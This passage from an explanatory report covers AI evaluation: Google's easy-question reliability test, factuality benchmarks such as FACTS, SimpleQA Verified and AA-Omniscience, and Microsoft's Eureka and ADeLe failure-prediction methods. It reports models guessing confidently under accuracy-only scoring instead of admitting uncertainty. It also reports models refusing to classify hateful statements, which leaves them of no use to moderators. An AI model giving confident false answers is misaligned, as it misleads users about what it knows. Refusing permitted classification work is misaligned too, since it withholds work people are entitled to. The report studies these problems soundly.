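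The leaderboard therefore ranks models at particular reasoning settings. Rojas points out that the order can change as companies adjust how much computing a model uses for each answer. A customer who chooses a cheaper, faster setting may get a less reliable model than the one on the leaderboard, especially for text.

### How far to trust the ranking

Google kept only seeds that had caused a mistake, so the scores measure how often models fail on easy questions that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong. Models would probably score higher on a random sample of easy questions.

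A question can get through the filter even if models rarely fail it. If all five models had a 5% chance of failing a question, at least one of the 20 answers would be wrong, and the question would get through, 64% of the time. With a 1% chance, it would still get through 18% of the time. The seeds may therefore include both real blind spots and questions that models nearly always get right.

The choice of the five models could still affect the ranking, because two came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. Suppose the test consisted of 150 easy questions, and each model was the only one to fail 30 of them. Google's models would have contributed 60 questions and OpenAI's 30. If each company's next model failed a third of the questions its predecessors had failed, and no others, Google's would score 87% and OpenAI's 93%. They would tie if the panel also included a second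 OpenAI model that alone failed another 30 questions.

This bias would tend to put OpenAI's models in first and second place, but they would also be expected to rank there if they were simply better at these tasks. One could tell these explanations apart by sorting the seeds by which model had failed them and comparing the rankings on each group. *Humanity's Last Exam* has a related problem, since its organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer.

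The small number of families also limits how precisely the test can rank models. The researchers estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw 136 families at random from the test, allowing repeats, calculate the score, and repeat this 10,000 times. They draw whole families because the prompts in a family are closely related and tend to fail together. A rough calculation gives a 95% margin of at most about 4.5 points either way for Astra's 92.4%, and at most about 6.7 for Carbon's 80.5%.

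The 12-point difference between Astra and Carbon is probably too large to be chance. The other three models in the top five average about 85.4%, 7 points behind Astra. A 7-point difference between two models is close to the smallest that 136 families can distinguish from chance, although it helps that every model answers the same questions. The test is much too small to measure single skills. Arithmetic has only three families, so a model that fails one completely can score no more than 67% on it.

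One of Google's Gemini models grades the answers from both Google's models and their rivals. Most prompts leave little room for bias because the answer is a number or a short list. Questions with a false premise are harder to grade, because the right response may be to point out the mistake, and the grader might give higher marks to phrasing from models related to it. Google's models did not come first, which is mildly reassuring, but they might have done worse under a different grader.

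Ordinary grading mistakes may matter more than favouritism. If a judge wrongly rejected one correct answer in 200, at random, a model that never made a mistake would get a family pass^4 of about 92.3%, almost exactly Astra's score. But random grading mistakes would scatter single errors over many families, and Astra's errors seem to come in clusters, so such mistakes are probably not the main reason it lost credit. Still, as models approach 100%, someone will have to check nearly every rejected answer by hand.

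Wrong reference answers are another possible source of error. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found that mistakes in the answer keys of existing benchmarks are widespread and can hide real failures by models. They called for "platinum benchmarks", carefully curated to remove such mistakes and ambiguous questions. Outsiders can check the 112 public prompts of *Humanity's First Exam* for these problems, but not the other 432.

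### Would people do better?

Google tested its seeds on people on a small scale. Faisal reports that for each seed in the final set, at least three of four independent raters answered correctly, and that raters got 90.8% right on average in a single attempt. If that average covers the final set, one of the four raters must have answered wrongly on about 50 of the 136 seeds. Some raters may have been careless, and some questions may be less clear than they look.

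On a single attempt, the best models already beat the average rater. The comparison is rough, since the models' figure covers all the variants and the raters' figure covers only the seeds. But it weakens the impression that people find these questions trivial and models don't. It's fair to say that a majority of people can solve them, but not that anyone can solve them every time.

Nobody has published a family pass^4 for people, which a proper comparison would need. A person with a 90.8% chance of getting each prompt right would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better or worse than that, depending on why they make mistakes. Someone who misread one question might get all its variants right, while someone who was bored might make more mistakes by the sixteenth. Astra's 92.4% means it isn't perfectly reliable, but without a human figure we can't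 tell whether it is less reliable than a person.

An earlier test, ReliabilityBench, had a larger human sample. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes it as 401 text questions, each in 27 versions, on subjects from simple sums to advanced science. Its makers asked 189 people in the US and the UK, aged 19 to 78, how hard the questions were and recorded how often they succeeded. Four raters per seed are enough to throw out questions that most people can't do, but too few to show how difficulty varies with age or education, or how often people make careless mistakes.

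### What the test leaves out

Kelly and colleagues limited the test to single questions and answers, so that the results depend on the model and not on its tools. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but the test less like everyday use. In everyday use, an assistant might avoid some of these mistakes by writing a short program to count the letters in a word, or by enlarging part of a picture before describing it. It might also have to deal with faulty tools and long conversations, which the test doesn't include.

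The test covers one of the four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues proposed, consistency, through repeated attempts, and part of another, robustness, through the variants. It doesn't measure models' confidence, so it can't show whether users would have had any warning of a mistake. It also treats all mistakes alike, so miscounting mugs lowers a model's score as much as miscounting tablets would.

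Rojas concedes that easy questions are a narrow slice of what people ask, but argues that people are unlikely to trust a model with complicated problems if it can't reliably solve simple ones. That seems to describe how people decide whom to trust, but it is weaker as a prediction of how well a model will handle complicated problems. AI ability is very uneven, which is why the test exists. A model that misreads a neon sign may still be excellent at checking a contract. Its mistakes are good evidence of how well it reads signs, but only some evidence of how it will do on other visual tasks.

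Six attempts per prompt, like Microsoft's check of 2,000 images, are too few to reveal rare failures. A model that fails a prompt 1% of the time will still pass all six attempts 94% of the time. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues discuss the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, and note that measuring such rare failures precisely takes a prohibitive number of answers. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails no more than once in 100,000 attempts, a tester would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. Even a perfect score on *Humanity's First Exam* would be based on only 3,264 attempts.

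### Have models improved in the past six months?

Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* claims that leading models have made "significant progress" on the test over the last six months. It gives no earlier scores and doesn't explain the progress. Some improvement is plausible because the newest models are much stronger at other tasks, but the way Google chose the questions would make newer models look better even if they weren't.

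Six months before the launch, the team was collecting questions that models of the time got wrong. If an old and a new model each fail 50 out of 1,000 easy questions, with no overlap, they are equally reliable. But on a test made up of the 50 questions the old model failed, the old model would score 0% and the new one 100%. The real effect must be much smaller, because Google used five models and accepted questions they failed only occasionally. A fair test of progress would run the old and new models on easy questions that nobody had chosen for their difficulty.

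If the progress is real, companies may have improved how their models process images, let them reason for longer, or trained them on the kinds of mistakes that spread on social media. The experiment on reasoning suggests that longer reasoning could explain some of the gains on text, but much less of the gains on pictures. Comparing finished models from different companies can't separate these causes, because each company changes many things at once. Such comparisons also can't show that the benchmark made any model more reliable. The test became public only in November, after the progress that Google describes.

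Leaked questions are unlikely to explain rival models' scores up to the launch, because Kelly and colleagues wrote new prompts and had not yet published any. Companies can now train on the 112 public prompts, so a model that does much better on those than on the private ones will arouse suspicion.

### The contest for new questions

A test of easy questions goes out of date quickly, because it can't be used to compare models once they all get the questions right. Google is refreshing the test through the Kaggle contest, where the public can submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong until 15 December 2026. Rojas reports that the $50,000 in prizes is Kaggle merchandise, not cash. He expects winning entries that expose new blind spots to help shape later versions of the test.

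The contest could correct some of the test's weaknesses. Google's team wrote the current seeds. Thousands of outsiders would think of tasks that a small group of researchers would not, including tasks in other languages and from other jobs. More questions would also narrow the intervals and make the scores for single skills more useful.

It could also make the selection problem worse. Entrants will look for failures in the models they can use most easily, perhaps the free ones, so those models' weaknesses could be over-represented. Since the contest rewards questions that models fail, scores may drop on the next version of the benchmark even if the models have improved. To measure progress from one version to the next, Google would have to keep some of the old questions and run the same models on both versions.

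## Have factuality benchmarks reduced false answers?

Newer models often give fewer false answers than their predecessors on factuality benchmarks, which test whether a model's statements are true. Some newer models give more false answers, though, and the published comparisons don't show that the benchmarks caused the improvement.

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". False answers therefore become rarer only if the model gets more questions right or abstains more often. Most leaderboards count only right answers, so a model scores no better by abstaining than by answering wrongly.

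### How Google's FACTS suite works

Google's FACTS suite has four parts, which test answers from memory, answers from web search, answers from a supplied document and answers about images. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) explain how they built the suite and report results for 15 models. A model's FACTS score is its average accuracy across the four parts.

The memory part has 2,104 short questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. The researchers started with questions that reflect the interests of many users and chose those on less common topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web for an answer to each question, and the team kept only questions whose answers were supported by Wikipedia, since nearly all language models probably learn from it. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then tried the questions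 without search. The team dropped every question that any of the five got right, and three people checked each remaining question. None of the five was among the 15 ranked models, which reduces the kind of selection bias that may affect *Humanity's First Exam*, Google DeepMind's 2026 test of easy questions.

The search part has 1,884 questions, many of which take several steps to answer. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. People wrote 328 of the questions, and software generated the rest from Wikipedia and Google's database of facts, for instance by replacing "John Lennon" with "Yoko Ono's spouse". Raters then removed questions with more than one possible answer or with an answer likely to change within five years. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so a company can't raise its score by supplying a better one.

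In the document part, the model must write a long answer based only on the text it receives. The whole answer is marked wrong if it contains a single unsupported claim. A model could avoid such claims by saying almost nothing, so the judges also fail answers that don't address the request.

For each of the roughly 1,500 image questions, people listed the essential facts and some additional ones. A model judge checks that the answer covers the essential facts and doesn't contradict the list, the picture or common knowledge. One model's description of a mural included all four essential facts but counted as wrong because it said the artist's name was in white text, when the text was black.

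Only the document part uses more than one model as a judge. Because models tend to favour their own answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each grade every answer, and the score is the average of their verdicts. On the memory questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each answer three times. Cheng and colleagues also tried a panel of Gemini, o3 and Grok 4 on these questions, and the ranking stayed the same.

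The document judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 answers. Their figures imply that GPT-5 rejected 69 of the 252 answers that the raters considered fully supported and accepted 22 of the other 68. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected 42 and wrongly accepted 35. Such judges can still rank models fairly if their mistakes affect all models alike, but a document score of 69% doesn't mean 31% of the answers contained a false claim.

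About half of the memory, search and image questions form a private set. Kaggle runs every model on both sets and averages the results, so a developer that trained its model on the public questions would gain on only half of the test. But the average hides any gap between the two halves. Because the facts behind the private questions are public, a company can still improve its memory score honestly by getting its model to learn more from Wikipedia.

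Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1% and GPT-5 with 61.8%. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose from 63% to 76% on questions answered from memory and from 64% to 84% on questions answered with search. It hardly changed on tasks using images. On tasks using documents it fell from 74% to 69%, so these scores give no reason to upgrade for work such as summarizing contracts.

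### The faults in OpenAI's SimpleQA

The memory part of FACTS resembles SimpleQA, an earlier OpenAI test. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced the test's 4,326 short questions, on which GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says the ideal model gets as many questions right as possible while giving few wrong answers. A judge therefore marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

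*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports many faults in SimpleQA's questions. Some reference answers were wrong, and some questions had several defensible answers. The test had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and about a third of all its questions asked for a date. A model that was weak on dates or on Colombia would have looked worse at recalling facts in general than it was.

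The Google researchers kept at most one question per source page and removed near-duplicates. They also dropped questions sourced from websites that restrict AI companies' use of their content. Then they balanced the topics and types of answer, checked conflicting sources and removed the easiest remaining questions, which left 1,000.

They also changed the grading. When a model gave 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the old judge marked it wrong because the reference answer was 8,282. The new judge accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. If a model lists several possible answers without choosing one, the judge now counts the question as not attempted, so a model can't score by naming every candidate.

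Accepting answers within a range raised the same Gemini 2.5 Pro model's score from 56.5% to 58.4%. Removing easy questions then lowered it to 55.6%. That removal may also have affected the comparison between companies, because when the researchers had to choose between questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new test than on the old one, as one would expect if its mistakes had helped to choose the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wasn't one of the three, scored half a point higher on the new test. It led on both versions, so the way questions were chosen can't explain its first place.

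Both versions combine accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions, using their harmonic mean, called the F1 score. It simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

Each additional attempt adds 1 to the denominator of the F1 score and, if the answer is right, 2 to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises the score on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the model's current F1 score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 55.6%, that threshold is about 28%, so only fairly wild guesses lower the score on average.

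The ranking is therefore a poor guide to how often models give false answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first although it answered about 44% of the questions incorrectly. Claude Opus 4, which came seventh, answered only 16% incorrectly and 19% correctly, and abstained on the rest.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that false answers begin in the first stage of training and persist through later stages partly because of how most benchmarks score them.

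In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If it sees someone's birthday only once, or never, it has no pattern from which to work out the date. But it has learned what sentences about birthdays look like, so it can produce a plausible false one. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the share of false answers should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

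Later training could teach the model to abstain. But if a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A guess at a birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

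They propose telling the model, as part of each question, to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) If a model is 60% confident in an answer, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. Under plain accuracy, the expected score for the same answer is +0.6.

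| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

### Objections to the penalty rule

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Better models would therefore still need the rule. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because plain accuracy still rewards a guess when a search turns up nothing conclusive.

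Specialised tests for hallucinations already exist, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests can't outweigh the many prominent benchmarks that reward guessing, so the prominent ones have to change. This seems right about incentives, since a company that makes its model more cautious will see it fall on most leaderboards.

The right penalty is harder to set, because a wrong figure for a lift's safe load could kill someone, while a wrong guess in a quiz does no harm. Kalai and colleagues concede that no single threshold suits every use. They propose stating the threshold in each question, so that a good model could adapt to it. However, users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model could learn to abstain when a test question states a penalty but still guess when a patient asks about a drug. The researchers acknowledge that tests without a stated rule are closer to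 ordinary use.

The argument also doesn't show that all companies build models that guess, only that they have a reason to. Accuracy rankings put similar pressure on Google and Anthropic, but on SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer 1% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 declined to answer 65%. Companies evidently choose for themselves how cautious their models should be, even when caution lowers their models' rank on a leaderboard.

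### Does the scoring change how models behave?

The same researchers tested the idea in a later paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They gave the original SimpleQA questions to four models and then tried a simple way to reduce false answers. Each model answered a question twice and compared its two answers. If they disagreed, it abstained. The paper's accuracy and net scores imply the following shares of all questions:

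| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The method removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three models and a third for the fourth. But accuracy fell for all four, so a team that chose its model by accuracy alone would have rejected the method. When each wrong answer lost a point, every model scored higher with the method.

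The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the questions, which changed how the models behaved even without the second answer. Under the 1-point penalty, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more as the penalty rose, but they were still too confident. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

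This is good evidence that a model will adjust its answers to a rule it can read, but weaker evidence about leaderboards, which would have to affect answers by changing what companies train their models to do.

OpenAI's comparison of two of its own small models is closer to that question. On SimpleQA, the older o4-mini was right slightly more often than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it was wrong almost three times as often. Google researchers found the same pattern on their own two memory tests:

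| Test and model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% |
| SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| SimpleQA Verified, o4-mini | 23% | 4% | 74% |
| SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 Mini | 17% | 60% | 23% |
| FACTS memory, o4-mini | 20% | 11% | 69% |
| FACTS memory, GPT-5 Mini | 16% | 68% | 16% |

Two rival companies got similar results, so the difference is unlikely to be a quirk of one test. On SimpleQA Verified, however, the models' F1 scores were almost the same, 24.6% and 23.4%. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones would have given them scores of about −6 and −50.

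OpenAI evidently built a more cautious model while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing. The comparison therefore shows that a company can cut false answers sharply without a change in the leading leaderboards. It doesn't show whether SimpleQA's separate count of wrong answers encouraged OpenAI to make the model more cautious.

### A leaderboard that penalises wrong answers

Artificial Analysis adopted a penalty in its own factuality test. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer from memory, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is:

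100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers score 0. This matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5, except that the instructions don't state the penalty.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the index. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each, but Claude Opus 4.1 came first with a score of 4.8 because it gave fewer wrong answers. It answered 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly, while GPT-5 answered about 49% incorrectly. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing every question would have come fourth.

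They also report a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. It is easy to mistake for the share of all responses that are false. A model with 90 right answers out of 100, nine wrong ones and one abstention has a hallucination rate of 90%, although only 9% of its responses are false. Another with 20 right answers, 24 wrong ones and 56 abstentions has a lower rate, 30%, even though 24% of its responses are false.

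This explains an odd result in The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the Omniscience Index in late 2025 despite a hallucination rate of 88%. It answered enough questions correctly to stay ahead, but it seldom declined to answer when it didn't have the right answer. This is dangerous for users, who get no warning of which answers are guesses.

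By October 2026, Artificial Analysis had included a 3,000-question version in its main index. Accuracy on it carries 10% of the index's weight, and one minus the hallucination rate carries another 5%. The second part means that guessing can lower a model's total. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 25. It earns 7.5 of the 15 available points. If it guesses on those 25 and gets 15 right, its accuracy rises to 65%. But its hallucination rate goes from 50% to 100%, because it no longer abstains, and its total falls to 6.5 points. Under the original Omniscience Index, the same guesses would have raised its score from 25 to 30.

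Kalai and colleagues wanted prominent benchmarks, not just specialised ones, to stop rewarding guesses. This change partly achieves that, but HLE-Diamond, which makes up 10% of the same main index, still counts only right answers.

### Have false answers fallen?

Splitting the results into right answers, abstentions and wrong answers shows whether any fall in wrong answers came from more right answers or more abstentions. All models in these comparisons answered from memory. The first row is from SimpleQA Verified and the others are from the memory part of FACTS.

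| Older and newer model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 34% → 51% | 3% → 5% | 63% → 44% |
| o3 → GPT-5 | 57% → 56% | 2% → 13% | 41% → 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | 63% → 76% | 2% → 1% | 35% → 22% |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 56% → 43% | 13% → 11% | 31% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 → Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% → 31% | 30% → 14% | 37% → 56% |

False answers fell as a share of all answers in the first three comparisons and rose in the last two. Gemini 3 Pro gave fewer false answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro entirely because it gave more right ones, while GPT-5 gave fewer than o3 because it abstained more often. When GPT-5 chose to answer, it was right 64% of the time, against 58% for o3, so its answers were more trustworthy even though it gave slightly fewer right answers overall.

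A model that guesses more often will get more answers right, even if it knows no more. In the *Nature* paper, when both small OpenAI models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini. Its lower score on the ordinary test therefore came from withholding answers, not from knowing less.

The last two rows show that newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 4.5 gave about as many correct answers as its predecessor on this test but guessed more often, and most of the extra guesses were wrong. GPT-5.1 also did worse than GPT-5 on the search part. The settings may have mattered, because The Decoder's journalists found that GPT-5.1 in its longer reasoning mode was the best model for complex searches.

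Search can reduce false answers much more than knowledge or caution can. According to Haas and colleagues, models get nearly everything right on SimpleQA Verified once they can use tools. An assistant with a search engine may therefore have improved a lot on simple facts without its underlying model learning any of them. The search part of FACTS is harder, and false answers remain common there, but they fell from about 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 12% for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models used the same search engine, so the newer model must have searched better, made better use of the results or known more to begin with.

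Search can't help when the model misreads a picture. On the image part, Gemini 3 Pro contradicted the image or the known facts in about 43% of its answers, slightly more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

These comparisons date from 2025, so they can't show how models from late 2026 would do. On SimpleQA, the best result rose from below 50% at the benchmark's launch in 2024 to 71% for Gemini 3 Pro in the *Nature* paper. The website Live in the Future gives unconfirmed AA-Omniscience figures for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, of 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate. If they are right, about 37% of its responses were false, compared with 49% for GPT-5 at launch. The improvement would have come entirely from answering more questions correctly, because GPT-5.5 was slightly more likely than GPT-5 to give a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one.

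More recently, Google claimed a larger improvement, saying that Gemini 4 Argon cut hallucinations by more than two thirds compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro. But that figure comes from the company's own tests, and it doesn't by itself show whether Argon recalls more facts, abstains more often or uses search better.

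## Can a test predict where a model will fail?

Tests can predict fairly well which kinds of question a model will get wrong, but much less well whether it will fail on a particular question. Two Microsoft Research projects address this problem. Eureka (2024) splits benchmark results by skill and test condition. ADeLe (2025) rates how demanding each task is and uses the ratings to forecast whether a model will solve it.

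### What Eureka found behind the averages

In *EUREKA*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models on eight benchmarks. They looked for benchmarks on which about half the models or more scored below 80%, because a test on which every model scores high shows little about how models fail.

No model was best at every task. On the picture tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate at ordering objects by depth, Gemini 1.5 Pro at ordering them by height, and GPT-4o at detecting objects.

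Changing the form of a task exposed other weaknesses. The researchers gave models the same kinds of maze, map and counting problems as pictures, as text, or as both. Most models did better with text alone, and only GPT-4o consistently did better with both. A team building an assistant to read floor plans could conclude that most of these models would need a written description of each plan.

In a test of whether models recognise hateful statements, GPT-4o was right 86% of the time overall but only 75% on statements about Jewish people. Several other models did far worse on hateful statements than on neutral ones, largely because they often refused to answer. Refusing may seem cautious, but a model that often does so is no use to a content moderator.

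Balachandran and colleagues also ran samples of the questions three times with randomness in the models' word choice turned off. On 150 instruction-following tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 14% of the tasks, although the standard error of its average score was only 0.44 points. Llama 3.1 70B got the same result on each task in all three runs.

Model updates made some answers worse. On MMMU, a test of mostly multiple-choice questions with pictures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the older Claude 3 Opus in all six subject areas. But on about 5% to 15% of the questions in each area, Sonnet was wrong where Opus had been right. GPT-4o was only 0.4 points better than GPT-4 Turbo overall, because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. When asked for lists of books, GPT-4o gave a markedly less complete list than an earlier GPT-4 on 20% of requests and a markedly more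 complete one on 11.5%.

Some of these losses would occur even without an update, since the same model can succeed in one run and fail in the next. In the repeated MMMU runs, the two Claude models gave mixed results on about 5% and 7% of the questions. If attempts are independent, a success followed by a failure should occur about a third as often as mixed results, or on roughly 2% of questions. This run-to-run variation therefore probably doesn't explain most of Claude's losses.

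A later Eureka study, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), compared nine models on eight tasks, including calendar planning and navigation. Longer reasoning helped much more on some tasks than on others, and it helped less as the problems got harder. On some tasks, an ordinary model came close to the average of the best reasoning models if it made several attempts and a perfect checker, which few users have, picked a correct one.

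Eureka's categories can show a developer what to fix. But someone has to choose the categories in advance, and a model's results on mazes don't reveal how it will do on tax forms. To predict one from the other, researchers need a way to describe both tasks in the same terms.

### How ADeLe works

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe every task by the demands it makes, using a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Their preprint, later published in *Nature*, covers 16,108 text questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek.

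The method starts by having GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need to do it. As a rule of thumb, each level should be ten times more selective than the one below, so about one person in 100 could solve a task at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4.

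One medical question, about a 58-year-old man, has these ratings:

| Rating | Scales |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences (which include medicine) |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, unusualness |
| 2 | Attention, finding relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, time needed |
| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one knows |
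| 0 | Learning and abstraction, understanding other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |

The researchers then plot each model's success rate against the level of demand, one scale at a time. At each level, they use only questions rated no higher on any other scale. The medical question therefore counts towards the curve for applied sciences at level 5, but not the one for natural sciences at level 4, because a model might fail it for lack of medical knowledge.

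They fit a smooth curve through the points, which has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(s × (d − a)))

Here d is the demand, a is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time, and s is how steeply success falls as demand rises. The model's ability on that scale is the area under the curve, which is almost the same as a if the model nearly always solves the easiest tasks. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, so it should solve about half the questions at a demand level of 4.3. The model's 18 abilities make up its ability profile.

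A model's ability score should depend less on the mix of questions than its average score does. Llama solved 62% of the questions used for its natural-science curve. Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower Llama's average to below 40% but leave its ability score at 4.3.

The steepness of the curve also affects how well a task's demand level predicts failure. With an ability of 4 and a steepness of 3, a model would solve 95% of tasks at level 3 and 5% at level 5. With a steepness of 0.5, it would solve 62% and 38%, so knowing the demand level would help much less. The measured curves were steep for attention and flatter for social-science knowledge.

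A profile can also suggest why a model fails. If a model has an ability of 3.5 in applied sciences and more than 5 on every other scale, it will probably get the medical question wrong, and the likely reason is that it lacks medical knowledge. Giving it a medical reference book should then help more than letting it reason for longer. Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on size, while models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and at understanding other minds. The finding about other minds is based on only about 300 questions.

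To make the forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model. Each predictor learns from the 18 ratings, a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and the model's record of right and wrong answers. The predictor is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree splits the questions using a series of simple rules, such as whether the demand for medical knowledge is above 3.

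### How accurate are the forecasts?

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* paper, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will succeed at a task. This figure appears to come from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 in the preprint. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a random task the model solves than to a random task it fails, not the share of forecasts that were right. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

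A predictor can have high accuracy even when it has learned nothing. OpenAI's o1 solved 84% of the questions, so a predictor that always forecast success would be right 84% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

Zhou and colleagues compared their predictor with two others that work from the text of the question. One used numerical summaries of the words, and the other was a small Llama model that they had trained further for this purpose. They tested all three on questions like those in the training data, then on tasks left out of training, and finally on entire benchmarks left out of training. The table gives the average AUROC, followed by the calibration error, which is the average gap in percentage points between the forecast and actual success rates. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

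| Questions | Demand ratings | Word summaries | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.84, 1.1 points | 0.81, 3.2 points | 0.84, 4.3 points |
| New tasks | 0.81, 2.2 points | 0.74, 4.7 points | 0.79, 7.5 points |
| New benchmarks | 0.75, 3.7 points | 0.48, 11.4 points | 0.69, 12.1 points |

On familiar questions, the demand ratings separated successes from failures no better than the trained Llama did, but their forecast probabilities were more accurate. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training a predictor on the ratings took four seconds on an ordinary processor, while training the Llama took 300 hours on a graphics chip.

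The ratings were most useful on new benchmarks, where the word summaries did no better than chance. But for o1, the strongest model, they had only a small advantage over the trained Llama. Their AUROC for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.70 for the trained Llama. For GPT-4o, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think such falls happen mainly because their questions don't cover enough different combinations of demands. They also say they have too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail.

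### Do benchmarks measure what they claim?

The same ratings can be used to test a benchmark's construct validity, which is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. A good test of logical reasoning should include easy and hard logic problems and require little else. If it also requires other skills or knowledge, a low score might reflect poor reading or missing knowledge.

Many of the 20 benchmarks have shortcomings. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* cites the Civil Service Examination, which is meant to test logical reasoning but also requires specialised knowledge and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, covers only a narrow range of difficulty. The finding about TimeQA is less certain because none of the 18 scales directly measures reasoning about time.

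Tests with the same label can also differ greatly in difficulty. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one. This could explain why some researchers report that models reason well and others report that they can't.

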